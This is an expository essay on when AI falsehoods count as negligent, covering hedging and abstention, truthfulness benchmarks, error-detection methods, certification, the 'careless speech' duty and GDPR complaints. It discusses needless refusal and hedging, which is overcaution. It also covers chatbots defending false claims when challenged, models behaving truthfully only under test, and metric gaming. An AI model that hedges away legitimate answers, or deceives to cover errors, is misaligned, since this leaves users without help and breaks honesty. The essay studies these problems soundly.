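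Companies sometimes have good reasons to withhold information from an AI system. A travel chatbot might answer some questions about fitness to fly better if it could read customers' medical records, but an airline should usually keep those private. The chatbot can still detect that it lacks the information and direct the customer to someone who has it. If it confidently gives a wrong answer instead, the answer is negligent even though the airline was right to withhold the records.

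### The cost of excessive hedging

A rule that penalizes falsehoods but not unhelpful answers gives developers a reason to make their systems hedge everything. Kate Soule, who manages IBM's Granite language models, argues in IBM's article that developers need better tests to find a balance between always guessing and always abstaining. Needless caution can cause harm. Someone who asks how much of a common painkiller is safe, and is told only to consult a doctor, may guess at the dose.

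Evans and colleagues compare constant caveats to terms of service, which almost all customers ignore, though users would see the caveats much more often. They expect users to prefer systems that hedge less, which would give developers a reason to build them. Users who want reliable answers might also prefer these systems, since a claim without a caveat has to be closer to the truth to meet the standard. But developers only have this incentive if users have a choice. An airline's customers cannot easily switch to another company's chatbot to ask about their tickets, and the airline may prefer that its chatbot give useless answers rather than risk a penalty.

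The scoring rule proposed by Kalai and colleagues discourages both false answers and needless abstention. At a confidence threshold of 0.9, a system that is 95% sure gives up half a point on average whenever it abstains. A judge who hears complaints about single statements cannot penalize needless hedging in a similar way, because an unnecessary "please check the fare page" is not false. Excessive hedging becomes visible only over many answers, so testers have to measure it alongside errors.

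Systems can often give a less precise answer instead of abstaining. Kalai and colleagues give the example of answering "Sometime in autumn" rather than "September 30". *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) describes a way to train models to be only as specific as their knowledge allows, or to abstain. This training doesn't guarantee correct answers, and models may give vaguer answers or abstain more often about people, places and other subjects that are underrepresented in the data.

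Using the same confidence threshold for everyone could have a similar effect. Someone who asks about a small airline in a poor country might get "I don't know" far more often than someone who asks about Air Canada, though the chatbot would be right to abstain each time. Lowering the threshold for the small airline would give its passengers more wrong answers. Giving the chatbot access to the airline's fare page would be better, if the cost is reasonable.

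## Testing a system for avoidable falsehoods

Complaints can show that a system states avoidable falsehoods, but not how often. Ten complaints about an airline's chatbot might come from a hundred conversations or a million, and customers who never notice an error don't complain. To estimate the rate, a tester has to collect a sample of answers, find the false ones and work out which of them reasonable care would have prevented. Most published tests omit the last step, so their error rates also include unavoidable errors.

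### From one statement to a rate

*Truthful AI* suggests several ways to express the rate, such as negligent falsehoods per claim, per question or per conversation. The choice matters because developers will try to improve whatever the tester measures. Suppose a chatbot makes 100 claims and two are negligent falsehoods, a rate of 2% per claim. If the developer trains it to add 100 obvious truths, such as "Air Canada is an airline", the rate falls to 1%, although customers still get the same two falsehoods. The rate per conversation would not change, so Evans and colleagues suggest combining several measures.

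A simple count also gives a slightly wrong fee the same weight as an invented refund. A tester could instead score each claim's accuracy from 0 to 1 and average the scores, but many half-truths could then outweigh a plain falsehood. Evans and colleagues suggest giving each claim a penalty of (1 − accuracy)^a, where a larger a puts more weight on severe falsehoods. With a = 1, ten half-truths that each score 0.5 have a total penalty of 5, while one plain falsehood that scores 0 has a penalty of 1. With a = 4, the half-truths total only 0.625, and the falsehood still has a penalty of 1.

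Rare falsehoods take a large sample to find. If a system states negligent falsehoods at a rate of p per claim, the chance that n independent claims contain none is

(1 − p)^n

Hilton's provisional target allowed one negligent falsehood in 1,000 unhedged claims. A system with exactly that rate would have about a 90% chance of producing no negligent falsehoods in a sample of 100 claims, so a clean result would prove little. That chance drops below 5% only when the sample reaches about 3,000 claims.

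Checking thousands of answers by hand is impractical, so Evans and colleagues expect testers to automate at least part of the work. Hiring people to talk to a chatbot during testing is also slow and expensive. A program that simulates customers may behave differently from real ones, so a system could be truthful during the test but lie to the people who use it later.

Deciding whether an error was avoidable takes longer than spotting it, because the tester has to consider what the system could have known and how much effort it would have taken to avoid the error. A tester can save time by judging only a random sample of the errors. For example, if a system makes 300 errors and 40 of a random 50 were avoidable, the best estimate is that 80% of all the errors were, or 240. Because the sample is small, the true share could easily be from about 70% to 90%.

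### Two systems and 1,000 questions

A hypothetical comparison shows how much the choice of measure matters. Two systems take the same test of 1,000 questions. System A answers every question and makes 300 errors, 240 of them avoidable. System B abstains on 300 questions and makes 70 errors on the other 700, 20 of them avoidable.

| | System A | System B | Which does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answers** | 700 | 630 | A |
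| **Abstentions** | 0 | 300 | Depends on the use |
| **Wrong answers** | 300 | 70 | B |
| **Accuracy** (right answers ÷ questions) | 70% | 63% | A |
| **Error rate** (wrong answers ÷ questions) | 30% | 7% | B |
| **Avoidable-error rate** (avoidable errors ÷ questions) | 24% | 2% | B |

A developer who reports only accuracy will prefer System A, even though its error rate is about four times B's and its avoidable-error rate is twelve times B's. The two systems make similar numbers of unavoidable errors, 60 for A and 50 for B. As a share of the answers each system gives, these errors are slightly more common for B, at 7.1% against 6%. B's lower error rate therefore comes almost entirely from making fewer errors that care could prevent.

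Some users might still be better off with A. It gives 70 more right answers than B and 230 more wrong ones, so only 23% of the extra answers are right. Under the answering threshold described earlier, A is better only for someone who would accept an answer with a 23% chance of being right. That might include someone playing a film quiz with no penalty for guessing, but not an airline's customers.

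A system that abstained on all 1,000 questions would have an avoidable-error rate of zero, lower than that of A or B. Testers therefore need to report both how many questions a system answers correctly and how many avoidable errors it makes.

### TruthfulQA

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built TruthfulQA, a test for "imitative falsehoods", which are false answers that a model gives because they are likely in the text it learned from, such as the claim that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. By contrast, when they asked GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, to multiply 1,241 by 123, it answered 14,812 instead of 152,643 because it had not learned to multiply reliably. They expected larger models to make fewer mistakes of this second kind but to become better at repeating popular misconceptions.

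TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. Lin and colleagues first wrote questions that some people would answer falsely, tried them on the largest version of GPT-3, and discarded those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote 380 similar questions without trying them on the model. Because they chose questions to make models fail, a TruthfulQA score does not show how often a model is wrong in ordinary use.

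TruthfulQA counted an answer as truthful if it avoided stating a falsehood, so "No comment" passed. To avoid rewarding silence, it also recorded whether each answer was informative. The best model result came from the largest GPT-3 with a "helpful" prompt that encouraged truthfulness. The paper compared this result with that of one person, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access and a suggested limit of two minutes each.

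| | Best GPT-3 result | Human participant |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | 58% | 94% |
| **True and informative** | 21% | 87% |
| **False and informative** | 42% | 6% |

Larger models generally did worse. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model replied only "You smash a mirror", while the largest repeated the superstition that it brings bad luck.

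Whether these errors were negligent depends on the standard used to judge them. A person with a search engine avoided nearly all of them, so they were negligent by a human standard. But all the models tested in the main experiments did badly, so a judge who compared GPT-3 only with similar systems of 2021 would have excused many of its answers.

The prompts provide better evidence that GPT-3 could have avoided some of its falsehoods. Changing the prompt significantly affected how often it was truthful, but not how often its answers were both true and informative. Better instructions therefore seem to have helped mainly by getting it to give noncommittal answers more often. It could have avoided some falsehoods this way even where it could not have given the right answer.

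Most later criticism concerns the multiple-choice version of the test. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025), a post by the AI researcher Alex Turner, showed that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% without seeing the questions. One weakness was that several wrong options might paraphrase one another, which made the right answer the odd one out. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, the test's creators responded with a version that has one true and one false answer. Models performed very similarly on both versions, so the creators concluded that earlier results were probably valid.

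They also reported that the most capable models now often score highest, reversing the original pattern. This makes TruthfulQA scores harder to interpret as a measure of negligence. They accept that the benchmark measures both background knowledge and a "truthful orientation", which developers can improve after pretraining. A better score could therefore mean either that a model knows more or that it has stopped repeating things it had reason to doubt.

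The two-answer version also contains clues to which answer is true. *Judging by the Cover*, a critique from September 2026, found that 25% of the true answers open with a negation such as "No", compared with 6% of the false ones. A simple classifier using six features of the wording, without access to the questions, picked the true answer 68.9% of the time. Removing the most revealing pairs left 476 of the 790, on which the classifier did little better than chance. The ranking of 14 models stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.915), so the clues are a bigger problem for measuring how truthful a model is than for comparing models.

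### Tests that count abstentions

Newer tests use questions with short factual answers, which are easier to mark. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 such questions. Leading models at the time scored below 50% on it. The paper leaves open whether a model that does better on short answers will also make fewer errors in long ones, which can contain dozens of claims.

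SimpleQA distinguishes wrong answers from questions a model does not attempt. Its summary score, the F-score, combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over attempted questions, and works out as

F = 2 × right answers ÷ (all questions + attempted questions)

System A would score 1,400 ÷ 2,000, or 70%, and System B 1,260 ÷ 1,700, or 74%. B scores higher than A, unlike on plain accuracy, but the F-score still encourages some guessing. An extra guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score. System B could therefore improve its score by answering questions it had only a 40% chance of getting right, although most of those answers would be wrong.

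Some of SimpleQA's reference answers were also wrong. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) corrected and filtered the questions into a set of 1,000, which models answer without tools such as web search. According to *SimpleQA Verified*, a guide from the research institute Epoch AI, 22% of the answers are dates, 20% are people and 19% are numbers. This makes marking reliable, but a chatbot's mistakes about facts such as a footballer's birthday rarely cost people money.

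A wrong answer is more likely to be avoidable if the model had a chance to learn the right one. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a test called FACTS Parametric, in which Wikipedia supports every answer, so models have probably encountered the facts in training. The questions cover facts that many users want to know and that either do not change or are tied to a date in the question. These features rule out some common excuses for an error. But they do not show that the model retained the fact, especially since the test includes only questions that models found difficult.

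Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put more emphasis on abstention. They work for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Their test had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in business, health, law and other fields. A program wrote and filtered the questions using authoritative sources. The instructions tell each model to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong, and another model marks the answers. The main score is

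100 × (right answers − wrong answers) ÷ all questions

Abstentions and partly correct answers score zero. System A would score 40 and System B 56. Since a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, a model can raise its expected score by answering whenever its confidence exceeds 50%. That threshold may be reasonable for general knowledge but is far too low for drug doses.

The test also has a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not get right. The rest are abstentions and partly correct answers. System A's rate is 300 out of 300, or 100%, and System B's is 70 out of 370, or 19%.

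When Jackson and colleagues published their first results in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, the score a model would get by abstaining every time. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. GPT-5 at high effort was more accurate (39% against 36%) but had a hallucination rate of 81%, despite being instructed to abstain when unsure.

Scores have risen a lot since then. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Removing questions that had become too easy lowered most models' scores in the new version, so the improvement since 2025 is probably larger than the rise in scores. Scores on the public and private questions are nearly identical on average, which is some evidence that developers have not simply trained their models on the public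 ones.

The leading models differ in much the same way as Systems A and B. Claude Fable 5.1 is the most accurate at 68%, but its main score is 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11%. Together with its score, this implies that it got about 59% right and only about 5% wrong. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but it is not in the top three overall, so it got at most about half the questions right.

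A model can also have a low hallucination rate because it knows very little and rarely answers. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest rate, 1%, on the previous version of the test. That rate would not be a good reason to choose it as a source of medical facts.

Of these measures, the number of wrong answers on AA-Omniscience is probably the closest to a count of avoidable errors, because the instructions invite the model to abstain. It is still too broad, since a model can be wrong despite having good reason to be confident. It is also a poor measure of products that can search the web, because the models take the test without tools.

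### Showing that an error could have been caught

Once a tester knows that an answer is wrong, they can ask the system the question again in a different way, or ask another system. These checks can help show whether the first system could have caught the error.

OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes asking a model for its best guess and its confidence as a percentage. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a customer, without hedging, that refunds stay open for 90 days, but reports only 40% confidence in that answer when a tester asks. It could have warned the customer that it was unsure, so the unhedged answer was avoidable. High confidence does not show that an error was unavoidable, because the system may be overconfident.

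A tester can check whether a chatbot's stated confidence is accurate by comparing it with the chatbot's results over many questions. If the chatbot gives 200 answers with 90% confidence and only 120 are right, its answers at that confidence level are right about 60% of the time. A developer who ran this test could make the chatbot hedge or abstain on such answers, so errors among them may be avoidable even though the chatbot stated high confidence.

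Judges who look only at single statements can also miss poor calibration. A chatbot that gives every flight a 70% chance of leaving on time, when only 55% do, may never make a clearly false claim. Evans and colleagues therefore recommend testing calibration separately.

**Asking again.** A model that is guessing may give different answers to the same question, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday. Counting different wordings would exaggerate the disagreement, since "You have 90 days" and "Claims close after 90 days" mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore group answers by meaning before measuring how far they disagree. They put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the semantic entropy is

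H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The logarithm is to base 2, so H is in bits. If all ten answers to a refund question mean the same thing, H is 0. If five give 90 days, three give 30 days and two rule out refunds after travel, H is about 1.5 bits. A tester would take that as a sign that the chatbot was guessing, although an ambiguous question can also produce varied answers.

An error can be avoidable even when entropy is low. A model that has learned a superstition may repeat it every time, so this check would miss many of the falsehoods that TruthfulQA tests for. Asking ten times also takes about ten times as much compute as asking once, which may be reasonable care for a medical question but excessive for a film quiz.

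The tester can rerun the question and let the system search for the answer or read a relevant document. If a chatbot states an airline's refund rule correctly after reading the fare page, it was capable of understanding the rule and only needed access to it. The tester must use the page as it stood when the chatbot gave the original answer. The tester should also check whether an ordinary search would have found the page, because someone who already knows the answer can pick exactly the right document. If the chatbot still gets the rule wrong, the source may be unclear or the chatbot may have misread it, so the tester can conclude little from a failed rerun.

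The tester can also put the question to the comparison systems described earlier, and should ask each one several times because a single right answer could be a lucky guess. A comparison system that abstains on nearly every question is not useful, because its abstention on a particular question does not show that it recognised a problem.

The invented figures below show how a tester might identify System A's 240 avoidable errors. The tester runs each check on all 300 errors, and the last column leaves out errors that a check higher in the table found.

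| Result of the check | Errors with this result | Newly identified |
|---|---|---|
| System A gives low confidence when asked | 100 | 100 |
| Its repeated answers conflict | 120 | 50 |
| It answers correctly with a source | 130 | 70 |
| Most comparison systems answer correctly or express doubt | 110 | 20 |
| None of these | 60 | 0 |

The tester would have missed 140 of the 240 errors by relying on confidence alone. Some of the other 60 errors may also have been avoidable, because a better source or a stronger comparison system might have exposed them. The tester also has to exclude any errors that would have taken too many resources to prevent, but in this example the tester judged that none of the 240 fell into that group.

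### Looking for the worst answers

An average can hide a rare but serious failure. A chatbot might answer 10,000 fare questions well and still tell one customer to travel without a visa they need. Evans and colleagues therefore suggest that testers also search for a system's most severe falsehoods by having people or programs try to provoke them.

They doubt that any system could satisfy a rule against all negligent falsehoods in such a search. Models behave erratically on some unusual inputs, and other systems, which fail on different inputs, would often easily recognise the resulting falsehoods. Those falsehoods would then count as negligent, so every system would fail the test.

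A more realistic requirement is that a system should not lie to cover up a mistake. After finding a false answer, the tester asks follow-up questions and presents contrary evidence. For example, if a chatbot has wrongly promised a refund, the tester can ask which page contains the rule, then show it the fare page. The chatbot passes if it corrects itself and fails if it invents a page or keeps defending the promise. Evans and colleagues think testers could train a program to ask such questions, which would let them test many topics.

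### Errors in real use

Tests before release can only imitate the questions that users will ask. Evans and colleagues suggest searching a system's first few hundred real conversations for falsehoods, if the users consent. When a developer makes a small update, conversations with the previous version are also useful for testing the new one.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran a study closer to ordinary use. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity with questions about the news. Professional journalists evaluated more than 3,000 answers in June and July 2025. The EBU and BBC reported that 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue. The most common was poor sourcing, in 31% of answers. The Sofia Globe,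 a Bulgarian news site, also reported major accuracy problems in 20%, including invented details and outdated information.

The 20% figure is a better guide to falsehood than the 45% figure, which also counts problems such as missing attribution that are significant in a news answer but are not false statements. Many of the errors in the 20% were probably avoidable, because an assistant that can search the web can check whether a report is out of date. But the study's categories do not separate these errors from ones that the assistants had no reasonable way of catching, so neither figure is a negligence rate.

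Differences between the assistants are better evidence of what was avoidable. Gemini had a significant sourcing issue in 72% of its answers, while each of the others had one in fewer than 25%. Since the other assistants did a similar job, Google could probably have prevented many of Gemini's problems. The assistants had also improved. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the share of answers with significant issues fell to 37%, from 51% in an earlier BBC study of questions about BBC news.

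All four assistants have changed since mid-2025, so these figures do not describe current products. The journalists who marked the answers worked for news organisations, which have an interest in how assistants use and credit their work. But they looked for excessive caution as well as error. A companion toolkit from the EBU and BBC lists refusals to answer legitimate news questions and an over-confident tone among the faults.

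A model may become less accurate when a developer or user gives it a goal other than accuracy, such as persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues, and checks the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. Training models to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, and prompting them to use particular methods made them up to 27% more persuasive. Where these techniques increased persuasiveness, they also systematically reduced accuracy.

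This suggests that many of the additional falsehoods were avoidable, since the models had been more accurate without the persuasive training or prompts. The evidence from prompting is stronger, because a prompt leaves the model unchanged. Training might damage some of the model's knowledge, though a judge could still use the original model as a comparison system and ask why the developer had made the model less accurate.

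However, a lower average does not show that any particular falsehood was avoidable. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the techniques worked by getting models to draw on more information. A model that has to produce many facts may go beyond the familiar ones and make claims it would not otherwise have made. Its accuracy could then fall even if its threshold for stating claims it had reason to doubt stayed the same.

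A tester could separate these explanations by asking the same model, in neutral terms and outside the conversation, whether each false claim is true. MASK makes a similar comparison to detect lies. If the model rejects the claim or expresses doubt, it could have avoided the falsehood. If it confirms the claim, the tester would need a source or another system to find out whether the error could have been caught. The model could also have left out a doubtful claim with little loss in these conversations, because a model arguing for a policy can usually choose a different argument. A chatbot that leaves out the refund rule, by contrast, has not answered the customer's question.

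## Who judges, and how the standard is enforced

Testing can show how often a system states avoidable falsehoods, but somebody has to decide which systems people may use and what happens when one misleads a customer. *Truthful AI* proposes two institutions for this. Certifiers would test a system before release, and adjudicators would judge its statements afterwards, when somebody complains.

### Certification and adjudication

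A developer would start by submitting its system to a certifier. The certifier would need full access to the system and a way to guarantee that the developer releases the same version that passed. Certification also has to benefit the developer. For example, an app store could refuse chatbots that lack a certificate.

Adjudication would start with a report about a particular statement, either from a customer or from an organisation that tries to provoke falsehoods from released systems, much as consumer groups test products. The judges would need a record of the conversation and evidence about the facts. The company could offer evidence to defend the statement.

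| | Certification | Adjudication |
|---|---|---|
| **When it happens** | Before release | After a complaint |
| **Evidence** | Tests of the whole system | The recorded statement, its context and the facts of the case |
| **Possible result** | The system gets a certificate or does not | The company pays a penalty or loses its certificate |
| **What it can miss** | Falsehoods that appear only in real use | Falsehoods that nobody notices or reports |
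| **How it could do harm** | Certifiers block new designs that they do not know how to assess | Judges suppress original ideas or censor particular claims |

The two institutions make up for each other's gaps, since adjudicators see real conversations and certifiers can find errors that nobody reports.

Evans and colleagues want sanctions to rise sharply with the severity of the falsehood. A chatbot that understates a $50 fee by $5 might earn its owner a very small penalty, while one that invents a right to a refund might lose its certificate. If a penalized statement later proves true, the judges should reverse the penalty where they can. Penalties also have to be high enough that a company can't expect to save money by being careless. If proper checks cost an airline $20,000 a year, and judges have a one-in-ten chance of catching an airline that skips them, the penalty has to exceed $200,000.

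Judges would not have the resources to investigate every complaint fully. They could start with cheap software that predicts what a full investigation would conclude, and investigate fully only if the prediction is uncertain or the company pays for the investigation. If full investigations were rare, judges could consult panels of experts, or give juries of randomly chosen people enough time to learn the subject. This arrangement favours companies that can pay, and it may not keep up with demand. *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* (Brennan, 2026) reported that complaints to Ireland's privacy regulator had risen sharply because people were using AI to write them. The regulator asked for "something short and to the point".

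A scheme could be voluntary, with certificates that developers display to attract customers, or compulsory within an app store, an industry or a country. A government can enforce a compulsory scheme more easily while a few companies control the best systems. Once many groups can build similar systems, some of those groups will be beyond the government's reach. App stores and other gatekeepers could still exclude systems that fail the standard, but this would give them great power over what AI may say. A developer might also evade the rules by having its chatbot pretend to be a person. Hard-to-forge certificates would help, because a chatbot posing as a human could not show one.

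### Careless speech

A legislature could instead impose a duty directly on the companies that provide language models. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, propose such a duty for the European Union. They worry more about "careless speech", meaning confident answers with small errors that only an expert would notice, than about obvious fabrications.

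An answer is careless speech if it responds to a factual prompt, presents itself as authoritative or correct, and has at least one of these faults:

- It contains false or invented facts.
- It relies mainly on one viewpoint where there are several established ones.
- It leaves out context that readers need in order to interpret it.
- It gives no sign of uncertainty where there is reason for doubt.
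- It cites no sources for its factual claims.
- Its references do not come from the texts it cites.
- It summarises a source inaccurately.

In December 2023 Wachter and colleagues asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot why Boris Johnson, the former British prime minister, had been indicted. He never had been, but Bing mixed up facts about him and Donald Trump, described a scandal, and linked to a *Financial Times* article about both men's troubles.

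Wachter and colleagues are less concerned about one such answer misleading one reader than about errors accumulating and later models learning from them. Their example is the Scots edition of Wikipedia, much of which an American teenager wrote without speaking Scots, by looking up English words one at a time in a dictionary. The site had few readers, so his work received little scrutiny. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to answer in Scots in January 2024, it also wrote as if Scots were English in an accent. The example shows the kind of harm for which no individual could claim damages, though it does not prove that ChatGPT learned the mistake from Wikipedia.

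Wachter and colleagues searched EU law as it stood in 2024 and found no general duty to tell the truth.

| Law | What it does | Why it does not cover careless speech |
|---|---|---|
| **Charter of Fundamental Rights** | Protects free expression, science and education | It mostly binds public bodies, and free expression covers incorrect statements too |
| **Rules for particular fields** | Require some accuracy from advertisers, journalists and researchers | They do not clearly apply to companies that provide general-purpose chatbots |
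| **AI Act** | Makes developers document general-purpose models, and test those that pose systemic risks | It does not require true answers, and a notice that AI wrote an answer does not tell readers whether it is right |
| **Digital Services Act** | Regulates platforms and search engines that carry other people's content | A language model creates content, so its provider is probably outside the act unless a platform builds the model in |
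| **Product Liability Directive** | Compensates people for injury, damaged property or lost data | Acquiring a false belief is none of these |
| **Draft AI Liability Directive** | Would have made some claims over AI easier to prove | Claimants would still have needed a specific harm |

The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the draft AI Liability Directive, so that route has closed.

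One promising precedent is a German ruling on Google's autocomplete, which had suggested "fraud" and "Scientology" after a businessman's name. The court held that users expect such suggestions to have some real connection to the person, even if they know that other people's searches produce them. But Google had no duty to check suggestions in advance and had to act only after someone told it about a false one.

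Wachter and colleagues want providers to have a duty to minimise careless speech. The duty would cover general-purpose models and the commercial products companies build on them. Providers would have to align their models with reliable knowledge and draw on a more representative range of sources, and the public would help decide how, through open, democratic processes. Providers might, for instance, add signs of uncertainty to answers. In a statement from the University of Oxford (2024), Wachter argued that current incentives lead companies to reduce their liability and maximise profit instead of making the technology more truthful.

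Despite the name, an authoritative answer that contains a false fact counts as careless speech even if no system could have caught the error. Care matters only at the next stage, when deciding whether someone has met the duty to minimise such answers, since that duty does not require eliminating them. Applying the negligence standard means judging the care taken over each statement, so it is narrower and easier to apply to a single complaint.

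The proposal's main advantage is that it covers one-sided and incomplete answers that contain no falsehood, but this also makes the judges' work harder. Every short answer leaves something out, so a judge would have to decide which omissions matter and which schools of thought an answer should include. *Truthful AI* gives its judges less to decide, since it aims to prevent egregious untruths without making AI systems conform to one view.

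### The accuracy principle in data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already requires organisations that hold personal data to keep it accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase what is wrong. Anyone can complain to a public regulator about errors in their own data. The regulator can order a correction and impose a fine, even if the error caused no loss. This is close to the adjudication that *Truthful AI* describes, but it covers only information about identifiable people.

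Two complaints about ChatGPT are testing how well enforcement works. Fortune (2024) reported that in one, noyb, a privacy organisation founded by the activist Max Schrems, complained to Austria's regulator that ChatGPT had given a wrong date of birth. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI replied that factual accuracy in language models "remains an area of active research". But ChatGPT could have declined to answer, as DeepSeek-V3 could have when asked for Adam Kalai's birthday.

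The second complaint went to Norway's regulator in March 2025. Arve Hjalmar Holmen had asked ChatGPT about himself, and it replied that he had murdered two of his children and tried to murder a third. The false story included true details about his life. TRT World's *ChatGPT cooks up 'horror story', faces complaint* reports that noyb wanted the regulator to make OpenAI delete the output, adjust the model and pay a fine. A noyb lawyer said that a "tiny" disclaimer about mistakes was not enough.

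Neither complaint had produced a decision by autumn 2026. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, a log of the Austrian case, shows that the regulator first tried to settle it, then concluded in September 2024 that Austria did not have sole jurisdiction. Ireland's Data Protection Commission assigned the case to a complaints unit in January 2025. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence*, a list of its cases, still showed it as pending well over two years after noyb filed it. Ireland has also taken the lead on the Norwegian complaint, where noyb's last recorded step is an update from June 2025.

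The regulators may have to decide whether an invented story is personal data at all. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, argues that it depends on whether the output appears factual or fictional. The truthfulness standard draws a similar line between statements and fiction. Holmen has a good case under Jansen's test, because ChatGPT gave the story in answer to a factual question and included details that identified him.

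It is also unclear what counts as a correction. ChatGPT now searches the web and no longer calls Holmen a murderer, but noyb objects that the false information is still in the system. A judge applying the truthfulness standard might accept this change, because the standard covers only what ChatGPT states. Data protection law may require more, because it also covers what an organisation stores.

Engadget's *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws* reports that Canadian regulators opened an investigation into OpenAI in 2023 and took until 2026 to announce their findings. Most of the findings concerned how OpenAI collected training data, but the regulators also criticised OpenAI for doing too little to acknowledge ChatGPT's inaccuracies and for giving users no way to correct their data. OpenAI agreed to explain more clearly how users can challenge an answer's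 accuracy. That may help people complain, but it does not set a limit on how often ChatGPT may be wrong.

Four answers show how the rules differ. In each case the chatbot sounds confident.

| What the chatbot does | Negligence standard | Careless speech | GDPR accuracy principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstates a refund rule although it links to the right one | Breach | Yes | Does not apply |
| Repeats a refund rule an hour after the airline secretly changed it | No breach | Yes | Does not apply |
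| Describes only Western theories, accurately, when a user asks what philosophers think about the self | No breach | Yes | Does not apply |
| Invents a murder conviction for a named person | Breach | Yes | Probable breach, if the output is personal data |

### How often judges would be wrong

Even careful judges could make more wrongful findings than correct ones. Suppose they review 1,000 statements, of which 20 are negligent falsehoods. If they catch 90% of these, or 18, and wrongly condemn 5% of the other 980, or 49, then only 18 of their 67 findings, or 27%, are correct.

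These judges assessed about 95% of the statements correctly, but most of their findings of negligence were wrong. Acceptable statements outnumbered negligent ones by 49 to 1, so a small error rate on the acceptable ones produced many false findings. For nine in ten findings to be right, the judges could misjudge only two of the 980 acceptable statements, or about 0.2%.

Complaints make findings of negligence more likely to be correct if people mostly report real falsehoods. If 200 of the 1,000 statements were negligent, the same judges would make 180 correct findings and 40 wrongful ones, so 82% of their findings would be correct. But a company could flood the judges with complaints about a competitor's accurate statements, or a political group could do the same with answers it disliked. The share of negligent statements among those judged would then fall again.

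Judges could also condemn only the clearest cases, or let companies appeal. Suppose judges who keep to clear cases catch 60% of the negligent statements and wrongly condemn 0.5% of the rest. In an appeal system instead, a second panel with the original error rates could rehear every condemned statement without knowing the first panel's reasons.

| | Correct findings | Wrongful findings | Share of findings that are right |
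|---|---|---|---|
| **One panel** | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| **One panel, clear cases only** | 12 | 4.9 | 71% |
| **One panel and an appeal** | 16.2 | 2.5 | 87% |

The appeal works well here because the second panel's mistakes are independent of the first panel's. But if both panels trust the same mistaken textbook, the second will confirm the first panel's error.

Certifiers have an advantage, because they need to know a system's overall rate and not which particular statements were negligent. In the example, the judges condemn 6.7% of the statements when the true rate is 2%. A certifier can correct for this if it knows how often the judges make each kind of mistake:

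true rate = (share condemned − wrongful rate) ÷ (catch rate − wrongful rate) = (6.7% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%) = 2%

The certifier could find those error rates by giving the judges statements it has already checked thoroughly. An adjudicator cannot use this correction, because it would not show which of the 67 findings were wrong.

### Capture and censorship

Deliberate bias would be worse than honest error. Evans and colleagues consider this danger serious and cite the Ministry of Truth, which produces state propaganda in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. A government could appoint sympathetic judges who would call its opponents' claims false. Later judges might follow those rulings as precedents or rely on AI systems approved under them, so the bias could outlast the government that introduced it.

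Such a body would attract pressure because many people would gain from controlling it. A political party might want to hide a scandal, or a company might want to hide its pollution record. Truthful systems would increase this pressure, since an accusation does more damage when it comes from a source people trust. Established companies might also lobby for expensive certification that keeps out new competitors.

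Judging only clear cases would reduce errors and opportunities for abuse. It works less well against a captured body, which can declare its opponents' claims clearly false. An honest body can also be sure of something that later turns out to be wrong.

For this reason, Evans and colleagues would let AI systems express almost any opinion with a suitable caveat. A system could say that the adjudicators would probably consider a claim false, and then present the evidence for it. If the rules banned a claim even with such a caveat, that would be a warning sign that they had become censorship. Caveats allow dissent, but they still favor the adjudicators' view, because if the adjudicators are wrong, a system has to add a caveat to the true claim but not to the false one.

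Several bodies would be harder for one group to control than a single body, and separating certification from adjudication would also help. However, somebody could capture any of the new bodies, and developers may choose the most lenient certifier. A decentralised system like Wikipedia has no small group of judges to appoint or bribe, but it depends on enough informed people paying attention, which the Scots-language edition lacked. Prediction markets, where people bet on the answers to questions, would give participants a financial reason to be right, but they need questions that somebody can eventually settle.

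Appeals can correct a mistake only if someone brings them. A developer that loses a case may find it cheaper to stop its chatbot from making the claim than to prove the claim true. Other developers would probably do the same, and the judges would have no new case in which to reconsider the ruling. Evans and colleagues therefore want judges to treat many rulings as provisional, publish their reasoning and keep reviewing the evidence even if nobody repeats the claim. Somebody would have to pay for those reviews, and developers would find it harder to predict what the judges will accept if old rulings carry little weight.

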